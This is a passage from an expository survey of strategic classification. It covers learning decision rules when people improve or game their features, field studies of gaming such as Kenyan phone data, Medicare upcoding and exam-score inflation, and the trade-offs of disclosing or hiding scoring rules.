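So far the decision-maker has known what makes someone qualified. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how well a decision-maker can learn this from labelled examples when people respond only by making real changes, which may alter their labels. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the learner should, with high probability, have an error below a chosen level $\varepsilon$. In almost any ordinary setting this takes at least about $1/\varepsilon$ examples, so no finite number brings the error to zero.

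Improvement can remove this limit. Suppose people will repay if and only if their score is at least 600, and they can genuinely improve it by up to 100 points. A lender that doesn't know the true cut-off sets it at 610. People who start between 510 and 609 improve to 610 and will repay. Those below 510 stay where they are and the lender rejects them, so it misclassifies nobody even though its cut-off is wrong.

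Setting the cut-off too low is much worse than setting it too high. If there is one applicant at each score and the lender sets the cut-off at 590, it accepts ten unqualified people who already scored at least 590 and another hundred who raise their scores only to 590. If nobody could change their score, cut-offs of 590 and 610 would each produce ten mistakes.

In the general model, each person $x$ has an *improvement set* $\Delta(x)$, the features they could move to at an acceptable cost. If a rule $h$ already accepts them, they stay put. If it doesn't, they move to some point in their set that it accepts, or stay put if there isn't one. Writing $\Delta_h(x)$ for the places where they might end up and $h^*$ for the true rule, the loss is

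$$\text{Loss}(x;h,h^*)=\max_{x'\in\Delta_h(x)}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x')\neq h^*(x')\right].$$

This counts a mistake if the decision could be wrong in any of those places, which amounts to assuming that people with several options choose the one that is worst for the decision-maker.

The lender can safely set the cut-off at the lowest score of anyone known to have repaid. That score can't be below 600, and the cut-off produces no mistakes as long as it is no higher than 700. If scores are spread evenly from 400 to 799, about a quarter of past applicants fall between 600 and 700, so 17 records give a better than 99% chance of a cut-off that produces no mistakes.

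### When is caution enough?

Learning theory usually measures the complexity of a set of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. For cut-offs on a single score it is 1, because a cut-off can accept or reject any one applicant but can't accept the lower-scoring of two applicants and reject the higher-scoring one. Normally, a set of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Attias and colleagues show that when people can improve, a finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learnability.

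To see why it isn't necessary, suppose everyone can acquire any features they like. The decision-maker finds one qualified person and accepts only people whose features match that person's exactly. Everyone then copies those features and becomes qualified, so the decision-maker makes no mistakes, however complicated the true rule is.

A more contrived example shows that a finite VC dimension isn't sufficient. People have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those between 1/4 and 3/4 are qualified, except at a single unknown score, and nobody in this middle range can move. Everyone else can move anywhere. The possible rules are pairs of intervals, which have a VC dimension of 4, but no finite sample will reveal the bad score. If the decision-maker accepts more than a quarter of all scores, there is at least an even chance that an unqualified score is among them. In the worst case, everyone outside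 the middle range moves to that score, and half the population is wrongly accepted. If the decision-maker accepts a quarter of all scores or less, it rejects qualified people who can't move, and they make up at least a quarter of the population. The expected error is therefore at least 25%, however much data there is.

In practice, people are unlikely to all pick the one bad score among those available. But the example shows why caution sometimes fails. A cautious learner looks for the strictest rule that still accepts every known positive, and with pairs of intervals there may be no such rule. Attias and colleagues prove that caution works for any *intersection-closed* set of rules with finite VC dimension. A set is intersection-closed if, for any two of its rules, the rule that accepts only the people both accept is also in the set. Cut-offs have this property, because accepting only people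 who pass both 600 and 610 is the same as using a cut-off of 610.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) gives the exact condition: whenever the data include at least one unqualified person, there must be a strictest rule that fits the data, meaning one that accepts only people whom every other fitting rule also accepts. Without it, any fitting rule might accept an unqualified profile, and people might move to that profile. If everyone in the data is qualified, almost everyone in the population probably is too, and any fitting rule will do.

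Their theorem also requires a finite VC dimension. This is consistent with the earlier result because the theorem covers methods that work whatever people are able to change, including when they can't change anything. The theorem also applies only to learners that must choose from the original set of rules. Without that restriction, Sharma and Sun show that a decision-maker can sometimes memorise the qualified examples and accept only people who match one. This works even with an infinite VC dimension, if everyone can move some fixed distance in any direction and the examples cover the population well enough.

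Labels may also be wrong, as when a weak student gets lucky with the exam questions, so examples labelled positive can't be fully trusted. For linear rules, and under fairly strong assumptions about the data and the noise, Sharma and Sun still reach the lowest achievable error exactly, while ordinary learning only gets close to it.

### When reaching the cut-off may not be enough

In both of these papers, the true rule determines whether someone who reaches a given score is qualified, and the published rule doesn't affect how far people can move. Shrivastava and colleagues drop both assumptions in their 2026 model. There, the published weights determine which feature people change and how far they will move, and someone who reaches a score has the same probability of being qualified as people who already had it.

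When there is a single score, they prove that the most accurate cut-off lies somewhere between the ordinary one and the one that guards against gaming. For example, suppose the chance of repaying rises steadily from 0 at a score of 550 to 100% at 650, and people can climb 100 points. With one applicant at each score from 400 to 799, the lender should expect these results:

| Cut-off | Mistakes |
|---|---|
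| 600 (ignores responses) | About 63 |
| 650 (allows for improvement) | 0 |
| 700 (guards against gaming) | About 12 |

With a cutoff of 600, a hundred people stop at a score where only half of them repay. With a cutoff of 700, the lender makes no bad loans but turns away some people who would have repaid. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the rule that guards against gaming is at least as accurate as the one that ignores how people respond. They recommend the rule that guards against gaming when the decision-maker can't estimate how labels will change.

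They also show that a decision-maker who can estimate this can learn a nearly optimal linear rule, with a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. They compared four methods on five datasets. These are the results for American census data on income:

| Method | People who responded | People who became qualified | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
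| Guards against gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Attias and colleagues | 135 | 85 | 36.1% |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

On each of the other four datasets, the new method's error was lower than that of Attias and colleagues' method by less than 4 percentage points. On one of them, guarding against gaming was slightly more accurate than the new method. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with Attias and colleagues is not like for like. Shrivastava and colleagues simulated the responses and the new labels under their own assumptions, which favours a method designed for those assumptions.

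### What zero error leaves out

As in the earlier case, everyone who reaches 600 will repay. People can raise their scores by up to 100 points, at a cost of 0.01 per point, and there is one applicant at each score from 400 to 799. Social burden is again the average cost to qualified people.

| Cut-off | Mistakes | People who become qualified | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
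| 610 | 0 | 90 | 0.003 |
| 650 | 0 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

All four cut-offs are perfect by the measure that Attias and colleagues use, because it counts only wrong decisions, but they affect applicants differently. With a cut-off of 600, a hundred people become good borrowers and qualified applicants don't have to do any extra work. With a cut-off of 700, nobody improves and half of the qualified applicants have to work for a loan they already deserved.

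Both groups of researchers acknowledge that effort by qualified people doesn't count as an error. Attias and colleagues add that their loss ignores unqualified people who could have met the true standard but can't reach the published one, and they propose a second measure that counts these people. For the lender, it would be zero at a cut-off of 600, 2.5% at 610 and 25% at 700. They prove that a learner with enough data can bring both measures to zero in a model where people can move only between linked profiles and the examples are drawn evenly from all profiles.

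Neither measure counts the effort of people who were already qualified. More data would reduce that effort, because the lowest score of a known repayer falls towards 600 as records accumulate. With 17 records it is on average about 22 points too high, which is only a small burden, but a lender that cares only about mistakes has little reason to collect more. The memorising method could be much harsher. If a lender accepted only exact copies of past borrowers who repaid, almost every qualified applicant would have to change something.

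Naggita, a co-author of both the Ahmadi and Attias papers, tested how much equally accurate classifiers can differ in how many people they lead to become qualified. The doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), scores a classifier by the number of qualified people it accepts minus the number of unqualified people it accepts, as a share of everyone. On artificial data, two classifiers reached zero error when people could change their features enough. One scored 100%, but the other scored about 90% because some of the people it rejected never changed their features and so never became qualified.

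Penalising wrong acceptances more heavily usually reduced errors, but on census data too heavy a penalty lowered the score because people could not improve enough to be accepted. Naggita simulated all the responses, so the experiments show how the algorithms behave but not how people would respond. The census features treated as improvable also include the statistical weight assigned to each record, which people cannot improve.

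A single pass mark can't suit everyone who might improve. But adding an easier target may reduce total improvement, because people who would have aimed higher settle for it. *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (2022) examines this problem for several groups at once.

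## How do real people respond to being scored?

Most of the experiments described so far used real records but simulated people's responses with a formula. The simulated applicants knew the rule, calculated without error and cared only about the decision. Experiments with people show how well they respond to a rule they know exactly, and what they do when they have to guess it.

### Ten hours to spend on an application

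In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise an imaginary relative on how best to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A bar chart showed participants the true weight of each part in the scoring rule. The first four hours spent on any part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and any further hours by 1 point each.

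| Parts of the application | Weights | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Similar | 27 | 21 |
| 4 | Similar | 25 | 14 |
| 2 | Unequal | 24 | 5 |
| 4 | Unequal | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important part. On average, participants spent about two hours less than that when there were two parts, and about four hours less when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 spent some time on the LinkedIn profile, although the best plan was to spend none. When the weights were similar, most people did well, and the rest spent too much time on the résumé, which had started with the lowest score.

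Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the errors to a known bias in which people underrate large weights and overrate small ones. But finding the best answer also required participants to balance the weights against diminishing returns, so some may have read the chart correctly and got the arithmetic wrong. The groups were small, and nobody's admission depended on the advice.

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a lender can be either better or worse off when its applicants are bad at gaming. Applicants who misjudge the weights may stop short of the cut-off, and if more qualified than unqualified people do so, the lender can lose more than it would if everyone judged the weights correctly. This can happen even if the lender knows about the bias and chooses its rule accordingly. It is a particular problem when the cut-off has been raised to guard against gaming, because a raised cut-off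 only works if qualified people increase their scores to meet it.

### Guessing what the assessor wants

Job applicants usually don't see the classifier's weights. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. When people think AI is assessing them, they make themselves sound more analytical and less intuitive because they believe AI values this.

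In one study, 1,138 people described how they approach tasks on two occasions at least four days apart. On the first occasion, people facing an AI assessor rated themselves 5.85 out of 7 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those facing a human and 5.42 for those not being assessed. A human assessor also raised people's ratings, but by less than half as much as an AI. With a pass mark of 6, 27% of the participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of their results might have differed anyway, since people rarely answer such questions exactly the same way twice.

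In another study, 1,789 people ranked their own attributes to win a place in a research pool, so their answers had real consequences. Again, those assessed by an algorithm ranked analytical attributes higher than those assessed by a human. In a later version, some participants first wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and they then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human. Participants were responding to their guess about the scoring rule, which a few minutes of writing could change.

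The evidence from actual job applications is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised an event-planning job on Upwork, a site for freelancers, in two versions. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for analytical thinking when the advertisement mentioned AI and 4.02 when it mentioned a human, but the researchers could not guarantee that applicants saw the versions at random.

People don't become more analytical in four days, so if the employer wants analytical staff, the change is gaming. It may also be useless or harmful to the applicant, since an AI assessor won't necessarily score analytical people higher. The studies didn't track anyone on the job, so they don't show whether employers end up with worse staff.

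### A gaming-resistant rule in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a rule that anticipates gaming, then paid people according to it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, which use similar data to decide on loans. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave cash rewards instead.

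In the first stage, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, and in others the app rewarded one behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th.

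These differences matter more than the average amount of gaming. In the researchers' model, a person with usual behaviour $x_i$ and costs $C_i$ responds to a rule with weights $\beta$ by moving to

$$x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta.$$

If everyone had the same costs, everyone would move by the same amount, and the decision-maker could simply subtract it. When costs differ, somebody who sends few texts may be rich or may just be good at gaming. The robust rule therefore chooses the weights that minimise the error after people have moved:

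$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i-\alpha-\beta^{\top}(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $y_i$ is the payment that the researchers would like to make to person $i$, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners or intelligent. Some faced a standard rule and others the robust one. For income, the standard rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty for texts by almost three quarters. The researchers also varied how much people knew. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the formula and could try out different behaviours on a calculator. These were the typical errors in the payments, across all the traits:

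| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was only 9% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. The 51-cent gap between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant for all traits together, but not for income alone.

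People who had to guess the formula guessed badly. Only 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75% among people who saw it. Most of these estimates are imprecise, however. Even among people who saw the formula, only 17% were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant.

The model predicted the results of the robust rule much more accurately than those of the standard one. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. It predicted $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was far smaller. This fits the argument by Jagadeesan and colleagues that a decision-maker who assumes people respond perfectly will guard too heavily, although the robust rule still did better here.

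Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. A lender that relied on expert opinion instead of an experiment would have at best a rough idea of its applicants' costs. In simulations, a robust rule based on these guesses clearly beat the standard rule for income, but did no better for intelligence.

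The experiment provides no evidence about improvement, because sending fewer texts for a week doesn't make anyone richer or more intelligent. It also differed from lending in ways that could matter. Payments rose smoothly with the score instead of jumping at a cut-off, and the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence to begin with.

### Which insurers exaggerate?

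Outside an experiment, the decision-maker usually sees only what agents report. In the United States, private insurers tell the government which illnesses their Medicare members have, and the government uses a public formula to pay them more for sicker members. Reporting extra diagnoses to raise the payment, known as upcoding, is illegal. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

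A high rate of diagnosis doesn't prove that an insurer is cheating, since its members may really be ill. Chang and colleagues suppose that an insurer whose members have a condition at a true rate $d^*$ reports the rate $d$ that maximises

$$R(d)-\lambda\,c(d-d^*),$$

where $R$ is the payment, $c$ the cost of exaggerating and $\lambda$ the insurer's reluctance to game. In their example, $R(d)=d$ and $c(x)=x^2$, so the insurer exaggerates by $1/(2\lambda)$. One insurer has a true rate of 5% and a $\lambda$ of 10, and reports 10%. Another has a true rate of 12% and a $\lambda$ of 30, and reports just under 14%. An auditor who went after the highest rate would investigate the second insurer, although half of the first one's diagnoses are false.

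Chang and colleagues prove that the government can't determine an insurer's $\lambda$ from its reported rate alone, but can still rank insurers by $\lambda$. Their method treats the choice of insurer like a treatment in a medical trial and estimates what two insurers would report about the same patients. The insurer that would report more illness is ranked as more willing to game. This requires records of every difference between patients that affects both their diagnoses and their choice of insurer. The method also attributes all remaining differences to gaming, so an insurer whose doctors are better at finding disease would appear to be gaming. The ranking also doesn't show how much any insurer exaggerates.

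In simulated data, the method needed fewer audits than the alternatives to find the worst offenders. The real Medicare claims don't record who cheated, so Chang and colleagues could only check whether the ranking made sense. An encouraging but indirect sign is that the ranking correlated with how common for-profit healthcare providers were, since other researchers suspect those providers of driving upcoding. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) addresses a harder case, in which agents may also make real changes.

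### When other people change the score

In the standard model, the agent being scored decides how to respond and bears the burden of doing so. In New York's high-school exit exams, teachers changed the scores instead. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found that too few pupils scored just below the pass marks and too many scored just above them. A sharp cut-off should produce this pattern, but American credit scores don't show it. Teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the exams, and the researchers estimate that they raised about 40% of the scores close to the cut-offs.

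The extra points didn't reflect any extra learning, but they still affected pupils' schooling. Dee and colleagues compared results before and after reforms ended the practice. They estimate that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. Inflating scores therefore helped some pupils and probably held others back.

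Officials may also take part in gaming welfare programmes. Where incomes are hard to check, governments often use a *proxy means test*, which estimates how poor a household is from things an inspector can see. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) describe two cases in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper on Kenya. In Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility rule, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. There were also anecdotes of families lending each other children. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. Inspections could catch the false reports in Indonesia, but counting the children in a house wouldn't reveal that some of them were borrowed.

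### Borrowers who see their own credit score

There is much less field evidence of improvement. The clearest comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021), an experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. FICO is the most widely used American credit score. The treatment group received messages saying they could look up their score. They later made fewer late payments than the control group, and their scores rose.

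The lender wants borrowers to pay on time, so this response improved the label itself. Among the borrowers surveyed, those who had received the messages were less likely to overestimate their score, which suggests they had learned that their standing was worse than they thought. But the experiment tested the effect of seeing a score, without a new rule or a loan that depended on it. Borrowers seeking a particular loan might have looked for quicker ways to raise their score.

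### Advice and cover letters from language models

An applicant can now ask a language model how to respond to a rule. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared such advice with the theory. They took 1,000 profiles in each of five settings, including hiring and loans, and asked three OpenAI models how each person should divide their effort, without showing the models the decision rule. On average, the models' advice raised scores and qualifications by about as much as the theoretical best response in most settings, and sometimes by more. It also spread effort more evenly across features and varied more from person to person than the theoretical response did.

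Xie and colleagues used formulas to calculate the effects on scores and qualifications, assuming that everyone would follow the advice exactly. They did not observe how people behave. Their results suggest that people who take such advice may come closer to a best response than the participants who had to work one out for themselves, but a study would have to observe real applicants to establish this.

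Language models can also write job applications. Before they were available, employers could learn something about a worker from a well-tailored cover letter, because good workers found it easier to write one or cared more about the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs. Employers there were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose letters closely fitted the job, but not after language models arrived.

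Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if letters carried no information. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are predictions for an extreme case on one platform. They also don't capture the benefit to careful applicants who are not native speakers, who can now have their letters proofread for free.

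### How common is gaming, and who guards against it?

No study has measured what share of responses are gaming, improvement or neither. Gaming is the best documented, but researchers have mostly looked for it where they already suspected it. The Kenyan experiment used traits that couldn't change in a week, and the Medicare method assumes that any exaggeration is gaming, so neither could have found improvement. To count all three, researchers would need to record people's labels after they responded and compare them with the labels of similar people who never faced the rule.

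People may often respond to scoring in ways that help nobody. In Nairobi, participants who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, and in the college exercise, most participants facing unequal weights wasted some of their hours. People may also put in less effort, for instance because they expect discrimination.

Podimata says the field still lacks a concrete application of classifiers designed with these responses in mind. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested such a rule on people who were actually gaming it, and they used their own only for the length of a study. They report that institutions usually drop the features that seem easiest to manipulate, or keep the rule secret and refit it from time to time. Medicare comes closer to an application, since the government has changed its payments to account for upcoding. But the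 government also spent about $100 million on audits in 2023, and upcoding still costs it many times that amount.

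## Should people be told how they are scored?

Many institutions keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming, and payments in the Nairobi experiment were more accurate when participants couldn't see the formula. But people who can't see a rule can't use it to improve. For example, a borrower who doesn't know which debt lowers their score most may pay off a different one.

Secret scoring rules also leak. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a campaign that collected data from the public to try to reverse-engineer the secret formula for SCHUFA, a German credit score. Other people learn about secret rules from friends or advisers, which gives an advantage to those with useful contacts.

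### What a wrong guess costs

Ghalme and colleagues study a lender that guards against gaming but also hides its rule, in the hope that people who have to guess will respond much as they would if they knew it. If $f$ is the true rule and $\hat f$ is what applicants believe it to be, the *price of opacity* is

$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f),$$

the lender's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. If the price is positive, the lender would do better to publish.

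Take the lender with one applicant at each score from 400 to 799, where everyone who starts with 600 or more would repay and applicants can climb up to 100 points. These are its mistakes if applicants know the cut-off or guess it slightly wrong:

| True cut-off | Applicants know it | They guess 10 points too low | They guess 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (guards against gaming) | 0 | 100 | 10 |
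| 600 (ignores gaming) | 100 | 0 | 90 |

If the true cut-off is 700 but people guess 690, qualified people who start below 690 raise their scores to exactly 690 and fail. Those already between 690 and 699 think they have passed, so they stay put and fail too. The two cut-offs give different results for only 10 of the 400 scores, but the lender turns away 100 qualified people, and the price of opacity is 25 percentage points. If the true cut-off is 600, the same kind of error stops the people who would have gamed the rule, and the price of opacity is minus 25 percentage points. A lender can therefore use secrecy instead of a raised cut-off, but combining the two is risky.

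Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, secrecy changes decisions only by turning approvals into rejections. This helps the lender only if most of the people it newly rejects are unqualified. They also show that secrecy must increase the error rate, making the "price of opacity" positive, if it changes the decision for a share of people more than twice the error rate under disclosure. Secrecy can correct only the mistakes made under disclosure, so if it changes more than twice that many decisions, more than half of the changes must be new mistakes.

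The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site, with simulated applicants who each inferred the rule from a sample of past decisions. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under disclosure didn't get one. The researchers also used the site's real social network to give each applicant examples from their own contacts. One applicant would have got a loan by changing nothing, but nearly all their contacts had been refused, so they guessed the rule badly, changed their features and were refused.

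"Qualified" in this test meant a good risk grade from the site, not actual repayment. The Nairobi experiment used real responses, and even the robust rule did better there when it was kept secret, possibly because payments rose smoothly with the score, so nobody lost everything by just missing a cut-off.

### Telling people part of the rule

A lender can also give partial information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a technology firm that tells candidates its interviews will cover lists and binary trees. In the paper's model, people begin with beliefs about which rules are likely. The decision-maker can rule out some of these rules, but not the true one. People then weigh their chance of passing against the effort or expense of changing.

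Suppose the lender's cut-off is 650, but applicants think it is equally likely to be 650, 850 or 900. Nobody can profitably reach 850 or 900.

| Announcement | Applicants' belief in 650 | Furthest they climb | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 33 points | 17 qualified people rejected |
| "It is 650 or 850" | 1/2 | 50 points | 0 |
| "It is 650" | 1 | 100 points | 50 unqualified people approved |

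Under the partial announcement, a qualified person at 600 is willing to spend 0.50 on an even chance of a loan, but an unqualified person at 599 would have to spend 0.51, which is more than the chance is worth. The lender therefore sorts everyone correctly, as it would with a published cut-off of 700, but the social burden is 0.06 instead of 0.25.

The announcement is true, but it works only because applicants think the lender might be using a cut-off that it isn't. If borrowers share their results and work out that the cut-off is 650, unqualified people will start raising their scores by 100 points. The model leaves this out because it has only one round.

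If a lender announces only a range for its cut-off, applicants may aim for the top of the range or make no effort, depending on how wide it is. Suppose the range is 620 to 700 and applicants consider every value equally likely. Each extra point in that range raises their chance of a loan by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth 0.0125 to them and costs 0.01, so applicants raise their score to 700 if the total gain exceeds the total cost. If the range were wider than 100 points, an extra point would be worth less than it costs, and nobody would try to raise their score.

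Cohen and colleagues prove that when decisions are based on a single score, fully disclosing a rule always minimizes the number of qualified people it rejects. Full disclosure lets in at least as many unqualified people as saying nothing, and a partial announcement sometimes lets in fewer than either. Finding the most accurate announcement is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists if people consider every rule on a finite list equally likely.

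Applicants may also struggle to work out their best response. This can take an exponential number of steps when there are many possible rules, and participants in the college exercise misjudged the weights even when they could see them. Podimata notes that researchers haven't settled on a standard model of partial information, so a lender couldn't safely decide what to announce based on one model.

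### Approving some people by lottery

Uncertainty can also come from randomness in the rule itself. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules that give each applicant a published chance of acceptance. Suppose an applicant's chance of approval rises by one percentage point per score point, from zero at 550 to 100% at 650. An extra point is then worth exactly the 0.01 it costs, so nobody gains by gaming. On average the lender makes 25 mistakes, about half of them bad loans. A fixed cut-off of 700 would produce no mistakes, but qualified applicants would spend about 50 units in total to reach it.

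Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the average amount that qualified people spend. They prove that, under a few natural assumptions about costs, nobody can gain by gaming at least one of the most efficient rules. Randomness can also make a rule more accurate. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and have the highest possible score, and the rest can reach that score for half of what acceptance is worth. No fixed rule gets more than 50% of decisions right, because the lender has no higher score to demand. Accepting everyone with the top score and a random half of those with the lower score removes any gain from gaming and gets 75% right.

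However, the lender may not keep its promise. Once nobody is gaming, it can decide more accurately by dropping the lottery and approving everyone with at least 600 points. Braverman and Garg prove that the decision-maker faces this temptation whenever a lottery is more accurate than the best fixed rule. If applicants expect the lender to drop the lottery, they will start gaming again.

Competition between lenders can also make gaming profitable. If two lenders ran the same lottery, an applicant at 560 would have a 10% chance with each, or a 19% chance of getting at least one loan. Climbing to 570 would raise this to 36%, a gain of 0.17 for a cost of 0.10. The lenders would have to coordinate to keep gaming unprofitable.

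A lottery also treats identical applicants differently, which the law may forbid. Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier instead, for example by restricting what the decision-maker can see. In some of their constructed examples, noise makes a fixed rule more accurate, and equally accurate for two groups with different costs. Restricting information may also be easier to enforce, since a decision-maker can't use information it never had.

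### When groups know different things

People who are unsure of a rule may also put their effort into different features. Efthymiou and colleagues find that people favour features whose weights they expect to be high and feel sure of. For example, an applicant who needs 30 points may know that a new credit card adds 10, while paying off a debt could add anything from 5 to 25. Opening three cards is the safe way to reach 30, even if paying off debts would add more on average. If people know more about how tricks affect their score than about how real improvements do, secrecy could encourage gaming.

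*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) considers groups whose members infer a hidden rule from the features and scores of their peers. In its model, people change their features only in ways they can learn about from their peers' records. The decision-maker knows this and chooses the rule that most improves the true quality of the groups combined, but one group can still get worse.

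Suppose a university scores exam marks and project work, and a point of project work adds 2 to a student's true quality while a point in exams adds 1. In group A, earlier applicants differed only in exam marks, so new applicants learn only how exams affect the score. In group B, earlier applicants with 4 more points for projects always had 3 fewer in exams, so new applicants learn only what that combination is worth. Members of group B also find change easier, and respond five times as strongly to the same incentive. The rules below have the same overall strength:

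| Weights | Hidden or published | Change in A's quality | Change in B's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams +1, projects +2 | Hidden | +1 | +5 |
| Exams −1, projects +2 | Hidden | −1 | +11 |
| Exams +1, projects +2 | Published | +5 | +25 |

The second rule achieves the largest total improvement of any hidden rule of this strength, because penalising exam marks pushes group B harder towards projects. But people in group A see only that higher exam marks lowered their peers' scores, so they put less effort into exams and become worse students.

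If both groups found change equally easy, the best hidden rule would use the true weights and both would improve. Bechavod and colleagues show more generally that every group improves when the groups find change about equally easy or share very little information. Publishing the true weights would help both groups much more, if people in group B can improve their exam marks and project work at the same time. The gain would be smaller if their peers did badly in exams because projects took up their time.

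Even when everyone has equally good information, some groups can gain or lose more than others because changing takes them less effort. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani) gives every agent a noisy signal of the rule. Suppose the rule has a single feature with a weight of 1, and the same change takes one group twice as much effort as the other. If everyone knows the weight, the group that needs less effort gains 0.50 on average after subtracting its effort, and the other group gains 0.25. If people instead take at face value a signal with a standard deviation of 1, neither group gains anything on average, because their mistakes cancel the whole benefit. With still more noise, both groups lose, and the group that needs less effort loses more because it makes bigger changes.

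People may instead combine the signal with what they already believed. For such people, Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap in net benefit is often smallest when the decision-maker discloses an intermediate amount. Suppose people already expect a weight of 1, but with a standard deviation of 1 in their beliefs:

| Signal | Low-cost group's gain | High-cost group's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
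| Exact | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The noisy signal produces the smallest gap but is the worst option for both groups. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that people benefit most from full information, even when withholding some would narrow the gap. They also find that when the groups start with different knowledge, disclosure can narrow the gap in scores if the high-cost group knew less, and widen it if the low-cost group knew less.

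### Advice chosen by the lender

A lender can tell each rejected applicant one change that would get them a loan, instead of describing its rule. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*, and call a person's ability to reverse a bad decision this way *recourse*. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) ask which explanations would benefit the decision-maker most.

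The explanation that is most profitable for the lender usually isn't the easiest for the applicant to act on. Suppose an applicant has a score of 560, and the lender approves people with 600 points, 75% of whom repay, and people with 640, 90% of whom repay. The loan is worth 1 to the applicant, and reaching 600 would cost 0.40, while reaching 640 would cost 0.80. The applicant would be willing to do either, so the lender mentions only 640, where more people repay, and the applicant gains a net 0.20 instead of 0.60. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this choice by arguing that the larger improvement probably leaves the applicant better off in the long run, but the applicant can't judge that without knowing about the easier option.

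The lender may also want to limit how many different explanations it gives out, since a competitor could use them to reconstruct the rule. Choosing the best limited set is NP-hard, but a simple method that repeatedly adds the most useful explanation achieves at least 63% of the maximum benefit. The lender can require the set to include targets for people with very different starting points.

All this assumes that someone who reaches a profile becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this may not be true. If the recommended profile includes an extra credit card, the lender may just be teaching people to game its rule.

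### What the law requires

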